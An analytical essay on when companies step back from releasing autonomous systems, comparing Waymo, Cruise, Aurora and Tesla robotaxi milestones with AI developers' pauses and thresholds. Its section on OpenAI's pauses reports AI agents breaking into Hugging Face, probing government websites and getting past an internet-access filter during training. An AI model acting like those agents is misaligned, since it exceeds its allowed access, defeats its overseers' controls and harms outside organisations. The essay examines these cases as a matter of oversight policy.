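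Krell still prefers six people to none, and he wants their number to grow with the models' capabilities. In the meantime, a small team can concentrate on the most important decisions, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold. It should also publish a list of what it did not examine, because readers may otherwise assume that it found no problems there.

Companies worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets, and a leak could also help attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole an access key for public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses.

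Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's machines, as they did at OpenAI and now do at Anthropic. The developer does not need to control their conclusions for this to work. When a developer redacts important evidence, a government institute with secure facilities could read the full report and say publicly whether it supports the conclusions. The public would still not see the evidence, but would no longer have to rely on one evaluator's judgement.

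The last objection is that outside review takes too long. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, while GPT-5.6, Argon and Carbon each went from limited to wider access in 13 days. A review of that length that started at the limited release would have ended long after the public had the model. Embedded evaluators can avoid much of this delay by starting during training and following each version as it changes.

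Some delay may still be necessary, although AI companies promote outside evaluators as a way to make the technology safer without slowing it down. An evaluator who finds a serious fault the day before a release can prevent harm only if the developer postpones the release. A developer could promise in its policy not to widen access until the evaluators have reported on the final version and the developer has published its answer to any serious objection.

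## When to go back a stage, and how

Going back a stage means restoring limits that a developer has dropped. A robotaxi company might put safety drivers back in its cars, or an AI developer might restrict a publicly released model to selected customers. This is harder than refusing to open the next stage, because customers and revenue already depend on the system.

### What the rule has to settle in advance

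A workable rule for going back has five parts:

1. **A trigger set in advance.** A robotaxi company could promise to stop driverless freeway trips if two cars enter closed lanes within 30 days. Without a number, its staff can dismiss each new incident as a one-off.
2. **A named decision-maker.** Someone must have the authority to impose the limit the same day, and should not have a bonus that depends on keeping the service running.
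3. **A limit that matches the fault.** If cars fail only on freeways, the company can keep them off freeways.
4. **A condition for return.** The company should state what the cars must do before the limit ends, so that a date or a complaint from customers does not decide it.
5. **Proof that the repair worked.** Installing new software shows that engineers have tried to fix the fault. Someone still has to test whether they succeeded.

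Going back a stage should take less evidence than moving forward again, because a failure is easier to interpret than a period without one. If two cars drive into closed lanes, something is wrong, but two weeks without another incident may only mean that the cars met few closures.

### Waymo on freeways

Waymo's robotaxis began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, and within a year Waymo had stopped freeway service twice. The table combines press reports with NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and updated in July.

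| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo or the state did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | The committee restricted freeway driving the next day |
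| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem | It decided to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | New software reached the whole driverless fleet | Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides returned | Waymo started in Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame | Waymo narrowed where its cars could operate on 6 November |
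| 6 November | A car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | California cited this incident in its restriction |
| 9 November | Three more cars drove into coned-off roadworks | Waymo reported the incidents to NHTSA |
| 11 November | California restricted Waymo's permits | Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market |

Waymo's retreat in May got several things right. A named committee acted within a day, and it restricted only freeway driving, which matched the fault and let the cars keep working on other streets. The condition for return was weaker. The restriction would last until the causes "could be identified and appropriately addressed", which left Waymo to decide what was appropriate. The company was already telling the public that it expected to resume the routes "soon", according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi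 routes after safety and software concerns*.

Waymo had also missed an earlier warning. After the Phoenix incidents in April, its committee limited freeway driving and ordered improvements. But seven cars were on Bay Area freeways on 18 May, so the limit had either ended or never covered them. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo extended freeway service to Miami that month.

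### Why the first return failed

Waymo gave two causes for the spring incidents. The driving system sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car would swerve away from one danger into a closed lane. The new software was meant to recognise zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned roadworks beforehand and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

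These repairs are sensible, but the filing doesn't include any test results, such as how many closures the new software encountered and how many it handled correctly.

Later incidents suggest that the repair achieved little. The filing describes 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and mentions others without counting them. From 1 October, 11 more cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo stopped the service on 11 November, so those 11 incursions happened within about six weeks. The cars may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, so the rate per mile could have fallen, but incursions were still frequent.

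Waymo brought the public back gradually, city by city. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) describes how riders joined an "interest list" and waited for approval. That limited how many people rode on freeways but did little about roadworks. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*, the company said freeway service would resume across its whole area, "including areas with construction". A better first step would have been to keep driverless cars away from all known roadworks while supervised cars tested the fix there. Waymo instead added Austin's freeways in September.

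Roadworks also vary too much for a repair based on past incidents to cover them all. Infobae notes that workers can change a road after a company has mapped it, and that the car must then interpret displaced cones, temporary barriers and hand signals. One plausible explanation for the November failures is that the new software handled closures like those of April and May but not some others. Waymo's July filing cannot confirm or rule this out, because it covered only the earlier events.

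The three incursions on 9 November are the most informative because they happened just three days after Waymo had restricted its operations specifically to keep its cars away from freeway closures. When a company does not yet understand a fault, its restrictions should cover more than the cause it suspects.

### What California ordered

The California DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. It called driverless freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. A spokesman told KQED that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed earlier incidents on 18 May (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

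Waymo must now show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will then review the evidence to decide whether freeway service can resume, and will keep the restriction in place if it still finds deficiencies.

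This condition covers more than the original fault, and it is better than the one Waymo set for itself in May because the company can no longer approve its own repair. But the department has not published the number of closures Waymo must handle or an acceptable failure rate, and it has set no timeline for its decision, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

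The order took effect on 11 November, six days after the Route 101 incident, and became public on 17 November. A regulator may need a few days to establish the facts, but once it has found an imminent hazard, it has less reason to wait another six days before telling road crews and passengers.

By 25 November, Waymo was recalling about 4,500 vehicles, and its cars still needed approval to return to California's freeways. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the company had already sent its fleet a software update for these faults. Waymo had also updated its whole fleet in June, so a new update alone does not justify a return, though it is a reason to begin testing.

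### How Waymo could prove the repair

A period without incidents is weak evidence that a repair has worked. The 13 spring incursions fell on three dates, and cars that meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so it is safer to count dates than cars. If such dates kept occurring at the spring rate, with the same amount of freeway driving, an unrepaired fleet would have a 5% chance of going 38 days without an incursion. Waymo would therefore need 38 days without an incursion to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and 380 days to be as confident that it had fallen by nine tenths.

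Counting closures would be quicker, since Waymo can send supervised cars to look for them. If the cars handled 299 varied closures without a failure, the true failure rate would probably be below 1%. That may still be too high, because a fleet that encountered 100 closures a night and failed at 1% of them would enter one every night on average. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% would take about 3,000 closures without a failure, so Waymo would likely have to combine road tests with closed courses and simulation.

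If the safety driver brakes before the car reaches the cones, nobody sees what the car would have done. The takeover should count as a failure unless the car's records show that it was already responding correctly.

California could then restore freeway service in steps. It might first allow a small driverless fleet that avoids known roadworks, then let the cars drive through them, and enlarge the fleet only after the cars had handled a set number of closures correctly. If any driverless car drove into a closed area, the cars would return to supervised testing.

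### Limits short of suspension

California's 2026 rules let the DMV take away part of a permit when a full suspension is unnecessary. The first column of the table lists the limits named in the deployment rules, and the faults in the second column are suggestions.

| Limit | A fault it would suit |
|---|---|
| Fewer cars per day, in one area or everywhere | Many cars stall together in a power cut |
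| A smaller operational design domain, such as fewer road types or no heavy rain | Cars enter freeway roadworks or flooded streets |
| Shorter hours | Cars mishandle night-time crowds |
| A test driver or support worker in each car | Engineers do not yet know the cause |

The list is not exhaustive, and the California DMV also mentions speed limits. The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit, but it can act immediately against an imminent hazard. After an immediate order, the company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force meanwhile, so a company cannot keep dangerous cars on the road by appealing.

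To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data to the California DMV describing how it has addressed the deficiencies. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. This keeps restrictions from outlasting their purpose, but the rules set no minimum amount of testing. A company adding freeways to its permit for the first time must drive at least 25,000 test miles, while one that lost freeway access through repeated failures has no set distance to drive before regaining it. The DMV can ask for more than the rules require, and it should do so in Waymo's case.

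The rules also leave the trigger vague. They do not define "unreasonable risk", one of the grounds for acting against a permit, as Inside Global Tech points out. Some discretion is useful because nobody can list every fault in advance, but the DMV could be more precise about a known fault. When Waymo returned to freeways in July, the department could have announced that two more incursions into closed lanes within 30 days would end the service. If the 11 cars Infobae counts include the three on Route 101 and the three of 9 November, five others also entered closed lanes during those weeks. That trigger might have stopped the service before 5 November.

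### What the partial restriction saved

Waymo kept providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets after the freeway restriction. It operates more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. A full suspension would have stopped all of its driverless service in California because of a fault on one type of road. It might also have put some passengers into cars driven by people, who crash more often on surface streets.

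A regulator that can impose a small limit can act sooner. If the DMV's only choices had been to revoke the permit or do nothing, it might have waited until a worker was injured. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who welcomed the decision and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before." The order was strict for one company's freeway service, but it was milder than the action against Cruise, which lost its driverless permits altogether in 2023.

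Even a partial limit can hurt a company's business. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeways could change Waymo's routes, trip times and prices compared with Uber or Lyft. Koopman expects the greatest harm to Waymo's airport business. Waymo therefore has a good reason to finish the repair, but also a reason to declare it finished too early.

The freeway limit addresses the construction fault better than it addresses the incident of 6 November. Police also direct traffic on surface streets, and a car that misreads an officer on a freeway might misread one downtown. The risk is lower there because a car covers about 37 feet per second at 25 mph, compared with about 100 at 70 mph, which gives remote staff more time to help. Still, the DMV should also ask for evidence about how the cars respond to police and emergency vehicles on surface streets.

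After California's ban, Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well, Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company told the Associated Press that it was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, which effectively returned its freeway service to supervised testing. Waymo deserves credit for applying the lesson everywhere, but California's conditions do not bind it in the other three cities, so it could resume rides there sooner.

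### OpenAI's pauses

An AI developer can go back a stage by shrinking the group that uses a model, restoring safeguards, or halting work on the model. At least once, OpenAI has paused internal use of a model built for long-running tasks and later restored it. That model had no public users to inconvenience, which makes internal deployment the least disruptive stage at which to practise going back.

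The training pause of August 2026 followed a much more serious failure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A rule for going back a stage would not have helped that week, because nobody at OpenAI knew that the trigger had occurred. Waymo's committee, by contrast, was reviewing the May incursions the day after they happened.

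OpenAI itself ordered the two-week August pause and then held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Delaying that run suited the fault well, because longer and larger runs give agents more opportunities to attack outside systems.

Less than a month later, on 20 September, another agent got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access during a training run and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

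*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), an Associated Press report, instead links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. The two accounts are compatible if the September escape made OpenAI take the earlier incidents more seriously. A published trigger for pausing would have made the reason clear, and might have led to an earlier pause if the summer incidents had met it.

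The September limit was far broader than the one in August. That was the right response to a second escape because the narrower limit had failed, and California was right to close all freeways after Waymo's narrower limit failed too. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That condition depends on OpenAI's own confidence, and it was presumably also confident when it restarted the large run in August. As of early October, it did not appear to have announced another restart.

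Under a stronger condition, OpenAI could first rebuild the environment in which the agent got past the filter, show that the new controls stop it, and have outside testers try other routes. It could then restart one small run and require a stated number of hours without any unauthorised connection. Staff would also need to stage escapes to see how many the monitors catch, since a log with no alerts may only mean that the monitors missed something.

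### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 by using export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The suspension lasted about 18 days, and Anthropic restored access after the controls were lifted.

The episode shows that a government can make an American developer withdraw a model quickly even though no law required a permit to release it. But export controls are a poor substitute for a rule about going back a stage, because they are designed to control the movement of technology. With a release rule, a developer would know which test result will close a stage and which will reopen it.

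The limit was also blunt, because suspending Fable, the version with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, took away ordinary uses such as drafting and accounting along with the risky ones. If the concern was misuse in a few subjects, the government could have asked Anthropic to tighten the filters on those subjects or let only vetted users work on them. A full suspension makes more sense when the filters have failed, or when nobody yet knows how badly they have failed.

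### Who can order a retreat, and what it can undo

| Retreat | Who decided | What had to happen before return | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May | The company's safety committee | Find and address the causes | Yes, driving resumed from 25 June and public rides from 29 July |
| California, November | The DMV | Satisfy the DMV that the cars handle roadworks and emergency vehicles | No, as of 25 November |
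| OpenAI, August | The company | Put new security requirements in place | Yes, the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | The company | Become confident in additional safeguards | No restart apparent by early October |
| Claude Fable 5, June | The US government | Removal of export controls | Yes, after about 18 days |

It is clearer who can order a step back for driverless vehicles than for AI models. Waymo can restrict its fleet within a day, and if it doesn't, California can restrict it under a published rule that gives the company a right to a hearing. No US regulator issues a similar permit for AI models that it could restrict, so the developer normally decides first. The European Commission can order a model restricted or withdrawn, but has had that power only since August. US states considering AI laws could copy California's graded limits without adopting its permits.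 They could let a regulator order a developer to restore a safeguard, remove a tool or limit access to selected users again, with immediate effect if the danger is urgent.

Software can make a retreat very fast in both fields. Waymo owns all the vehicles it recalled in June, so it could install the remedy across the fleet in two weeks without asking owners to visit a garage. A developer that hosts its own model has similar control and can switch customers back to an earlier version while it repairs the new one, if it has kept the old version running. Waymo would lose much of this control if it sold cars to private owners, as would a developer if it published its model's weights.

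The fields differ most in what remains after the system stops. A robotaxi taken off the freeway no longer endangers the road crew, although any injury it has caused cannot be undone. An AI agent may leave behind stolen passwords, a copy of its code or a hidden way back into a server, and these can keep doing harm after the developer switches it off. A plan for taking an AI model back a stage therefore has to include clean-up. Before restarting the model, the developer should preserve its records, warn every organisation the agent may have reached, replace exposed passwords and check for leftover programs.

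## How vehicle developers' own milestones fared under competition

A company that sees a rival carrying passengers has a reason to start its next stage early. Cruise, Aurora and Tesla all promised driverless service under this pressure, and none kept to its original plan. The table compares what each promised, the condition it attached, and who could tell whether it had met that condition.

| Promise | Condition | What happened | Who could check the condition |
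|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: paid driverless rides across San Francisco in 2023 | State permits | Began in August, ended in October | State regulators, relying largely on Cruise's information |
| Aurora: driverless trucks by the end of 2024 | A finished safety case | Launched in April 2025 | Aurora |
| Aurora: nobody in the driver's seat | The same safety case | An observer moved into the seat in May 2025 | Aurora, and the truck's maker for its own parts |
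| Tesla: no safety monitors in much of Austin by the end of 2025 | No published pass mark | Began on 22 January 2026 | Tesla |
| Tesla: seven more markets by mid-2026 | Permits in some states | Five open by early September, two still waiting in November | State regulators, where a permit was necessary |

### Cruise and what its regulators saw

Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), planned to open a robotaxi service in 2019 but decided that summer that it needed more testing and gave no new date. By 2023 it was under pressure to grow. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in revenue of $1 billion in 2025 and $50 billion a year by 2030, targets that did not depend on how safely the cars drove. GM lost about $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023.

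On 10 August 2023, the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from the city's fire and police departments. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night. Cruise agreed but continued to expand in other states.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

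Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. The department later said that the video it saw ended at the first stop, that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and that Cruise supplied the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video at the meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

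Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Staff had intended to show the full video, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. The lawyers did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators and a failure to understand the company's duty to be open.

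Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, which had received crash reports that omitted the dragging. Under a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors, it also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. These penalties total about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM cited the cost of growing and an increasingly competitive market.

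The suspension therefore mattered far more than the fines, and the DMV could impose it only because Cruise needed a permit. But the DMV took 22 days to act, largely because it lacked the most important fact. A regulator that depends on a company's account of a crash should get the full recording directly, as California's 2026 rules now allow.

Competition probably added to the pressure on Cruise, but it cannot by itself explain Cruise's failure. Waymo received the same permission on the same day, faced the same rival and kept its permits.

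### Aurora's readiness score

Aurora, which develops a driving system for heavy trucks, built a safety case for its first route, between Dallas and Houston. It published its progress as the Autonomy Readiness Measure, a weighted percentage of the safety case's claims that it had completed. Aurora's milestone was finishing the case, and it said it would not launch before then.

Aurora moved its target date several times, first aiming for late 2023 and then for 2024. In November 2023, it still expected an "on-schedule commercial launch at the end of 2024" and reported strong progress on the safety case, according to The Trucker's *Aurora announces 3Q 2023 results* (2023). In October 2024, with the score above 90%, Aurora postponed the launch again because it needed more time to validate the remaining claims. It set a new date of April 2025, which it met.

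Publishing the score seems to have made the last delay easier, because Aurora could tell investors which job it still had to finish. A company that has published only a date cannot show how close it is when it has to admit that it is late. The score also created some pressure against delay, since a company that reports 90% or more appears to be nearly done. A percentage does not show that the last few claims in a safety case may be the hardest.

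I would not give the score too much credit. Aurora had raised new capital in the summer of 2024, so it could afford to wait a few more months. Outsiders also could not inspect the claims or their weights, and Aurora decided when each claim was complete, so the public could not tell whether it had waited long enough.

### A truck maker's request

In April 2025, Aurora's trucks began driving on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person there because the vehicles contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though it said it did not need anyone in the seat to operate safely. The observer was not responsible for driving, so the trucks were still driverless in the strict sense, but an empty cab had been part of the appeal.

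PACCAR could do something that was not then any Texas official's job. It knew its own parts. A serious crash could damage its reputation, and it had less to gain than Aurora from an early launch. Aurora depended on PACCAR for vehicles, so it had good reason to comply.

A partner's veto has limits because a developer can look for another partner. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reports that by autumn 2025 Aurora planned to run a fleet of International trucks without an observer, fitting the equipment itself. It also expected new hardware in the second quarter of 2026 to allow driverless trips without an observer. International might apply equally strict standards, but PACCAR's objection would not bind it.

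Aurora opened later stages in a sensible order. Aurora (2026) describes software releases that validated the Dallas–Houston route, then night driving, then the route to El Paso. A fourth release, in February 2026, added Phoenix and allowed driverless trips in rain, fog and heavy wind. Bad weather had constrained the company's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, so Aurora had given up a lot of business by keeping that limit. Aurora says it ran more than four million tests before clearing the release, but outsiders can learn little from that number without knowing how many tests failed and what the pass mark was.

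Aurora next aims to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026. The company says its second-generation trucks arrived in July, but hardware shortages and quality checks then slowed assembly. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that management expected to reach its target production rate only by early December. That leaves little time to build hundreds of trucks.

The pressure to speed up is also growing. Aurora lost $234 million in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $3 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026), and it does not expect positive free cash flow until 2028. If it needs to raise more money before then, it may find another long delay much harder to accept than the one in 2024.

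### Tesla's dates

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In January 2025 he promised paid rides in Austin that June with nobody supervising the car. Tesla opened the service in June with about a dozen cars, but each carried a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

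Aurora had postponed its launch rather than drop its condition, while Tesla launched on the promised date without the main part of what it had promised. Tesla was right to use monitors as a precaution, but anyone who checked only the launch date would have concluded that it had kept its promise.

Musk also told investors that Tesla's robotaxi service would reach half of the US population by the end of 2025. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that when the deadline passed, the service still ran only in Austin and, with human drivers, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla then named seven more markets for the first half of 2026. By early September it had opened five of them: Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In November, Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) still listed Tesla's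 driverless rides only in Texas and Florida, so the other two markets, Phoenix and Las Vegas, had not opened.

Tesla can benefit just from announcing progress. Its shares closed at their highest level of 2025 after Musk said driverless tests had begun in Austin, according to Ya Libnan's *Tesla shares close at 2025 high after Musk confirms driverless Robotaxi tests* (2025). Tesla has much more money than Aurora, but its car sales have been weak, and robotaxis are central to its attempt to win back investors.

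### The evidence for removing the monitors

Tesla said in mid-December 2025 that it was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside. On 22 January 2026, it began counting miles driven without an employee on board to supervise. It had not published a maximum crash rate or a minimum distance to meet before taking this step.

The public evidence at the time was not reassuring. Tesla had reported 14 crashes since the launch, and Fortune (2026) estimated that its cars had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January, or about one crash every 57,000 miles. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, had already told reporters that seven crashes were too many for such a small fleet with a supervisor in every car. Tesla withheld the written description of each crash, so outsiders could not judge how many the software had caused.

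Jacobs compares Tesla's record with that of human drivers, who have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. That is unfair to Tesla, because its reports to NHTSA also include minor contacts. Waymo is a better comparison. Its driverless cars in the IIHS sample had a crash of any kind about once every 134,000 miles, so the crash rate of Tesla's supervised cars was about 2.4 times as high. With only 14 crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.3 to 3.9, and the fleets drove on different streets under different versions of the reporting rules. But the gap was still a reason for Tesla to keep the monitors longer, or at least to explain what had changed.

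Tesla's later record looks better. In July 2026, it claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The claim was hard to check because Tesla decided which incidents were notable. At its Cybercab event on 3 September, it announced one million unsupervised miles (Teslarati, 2026, *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*). In October, it published a fuller safety report that gave mileage by city and described its method, which made outside checks possible for the first time.

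### What Tesla's zero injuries includes

The October report covers 3.1 million miles driven without a monitor between 22 January and 18 October 2026. Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla gives an example of a crash it excluded, in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Not blaming the robotaxi seems reasonable, but the comparison with 9.1 is fair only if Tesla applied the same rule to human drivers.

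A September crash in Dallas is harder to reconcile with the claim. A robotaxi carrying two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider later reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Tesla may not accept that the rider was injured, or may have excluded the crash for some other reason.

These choices matter because the crash counts are small. A fleet with the human rate in the IIHS study, 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, would average 4.6 injury crashes over this distance.

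| Injury crashes counted | Chance that a fleet only as safe as human drivers does this well |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 6% |
| Two | 16% |

Tesla has fairly good evidence that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do if zero is the right count, but the evidence is weak if both of the crashes above belong in the count. The IIHS study covered other cities and mostly other streets, so these percentages are only a guide.

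AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 crash reports in the federal data since Tesla's robotaxi service began, with a median speed of 1 mph and none on a highway. The count has risen by 29 since January, while the cars drove more than three million additional miles, so the crash rate has probably fallen by about half. The low speeds are partly due to where Tesla lets the cars drive, so the reports are little evidence of how the cars would perform on freeway trips to the airport.

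Remote operators can still take control of Tesla's "unsupervised" robotaxis. Five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes happened after a remote operator took control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026). Two of them happened before Tesla removed the monitors from the cars, and the cars were moving slowly in the crashes where the speed is known. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over. If they do so often, removing the monitors moved part of the supervision out of the car but didn't end it. NHTSA is also looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded the speed limit near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

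### The Cybercab and a fleet of 1,500

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying public passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox had obtained a federal exemption for a similar design, but Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab met all applicable federal standards.

NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. The agency is examining how far the certification relied on Tesla's view that some standards do not apply to a car like the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said that no reasonable interpretation would let the Cybercab comply, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. If NHTSA agrees, Tesla may need an exemption, which would limit it to 2,500 vehicles a year.

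The investigation has not slowed the fleet's growth. NHTSA asked Tesla for answers by 30 September, then extended the deadline, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026). Tesla had 45 Cybercabs authorised for commercial use in Texas at the launch and 822 by 25 November, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. With 734 Model Ys, its registered Texas fleet totalled 1,556 vehicles, up from 42 in May.

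Texas does not report how many of these cars carry riders. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) notes that some may be in testing or temporarily out of service. Tesla passed Waymo in the number of registered cars in November, which gives Tesla more room to grow but does not mean that it provides more rides.

Tesla has also started inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, with deliveries planned for December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Selling to customers would begin another stage of release before NHTSA has decided whether the car complies, and that stage would be harder to reverse because customers would own the cars.

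### Why some milestones held

All three companies missed target dates, but a missed date can be a good sign. Aurora postponed its launch in October 2024 to hold to its milestone. A better test is whether a company opened a stage before meeting the condition it had set, which can be checked only if the condition was clear.

An outside permit had the clearest effect. Tesla offers the best comparison because it faced the same competitors in three states with different rules. In Texas, where a company mainly certifies its own readiness, Tesla registered more than 1,500 vehicles. In Nevada, it asked to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas, but the regulator allowed 10, capped their speed at 45 mph and barred airport pickups (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). In California, Tesla had not applied for a driverless testing permit by December 2025, and its Bay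 Area cars still had a human supervisor on board in autumn 2026.

This shows that a permit can limit the size of a fleet, but not that ten vehicles is the right limit. Nevada's cap could be delaying a service that is safer than human drivers. A regulator that sets such a low cap should also publish what the company must do to have it raised.

PACCAR's request worked much like a permit, because Aurora could not easily ignore it. Published data had a weaker effect. Aurora used its score to help explain a delay, and outsiders could use Tesla's mileage to question its injury claim, but readers could not stop either company from moving to its next stage. Data has more effect when it is used by someone with the authority to refuse, and Cruise's case shows that this authority is weaker when the data is incomplete.

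The effect of financial pressure is harder to judge. Cruise and Aurora both lost a great deal of money, yet Aurora waited for its safety case. Tesla had more cash than either and still removed its monitors without a published test. Rivalry and investors' hopes may matter as much as the risk of running out of money.

Three cases cannot separate these causes, because trucks on a fixed route differ from taxis in a city, and the companies also differ in their leaders, technology and home states. The three companies are well known partly because something dramatic happened to them, so the comparison would miss a company that quietly kept to its plan. Waymo is a partial check that complicates the pattern. It had permits and published more data than any of the three, but it still returned to freeways before fixing its problem with roadworks.

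Whether a company kept to its milestones also doesn't show how safe its vehicles were. Tesla may have removed its monitors at a reasonable time, and Aurora may have waited longer than it needed to. To find out, researchers would need each company's crash and mileage data from before and after every change of stage, including the months of supervised driving that Tesla's safety report leaves out.

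## How AI developers' own thresholds fared under competition

No AI developer in the United States needs a permit to release a model, whereas Tesla needed one to put robotaxis in Las Vegas. When a rival is about to release a comparable model, a developer's own threshold may be the only thing preventing it from releasing its own. Several companies have rewritten their policies to account for rivals, and the main cases of restraint in 2026 did not result from a threshold published in advance.

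### Why a company releases early

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates why these thresholds are hard to keep. Two developers each have a model that has crossed a capability threshold, but neither has finished the safeguards. Each can hold its model back or release it early.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

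If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A gains 1 by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

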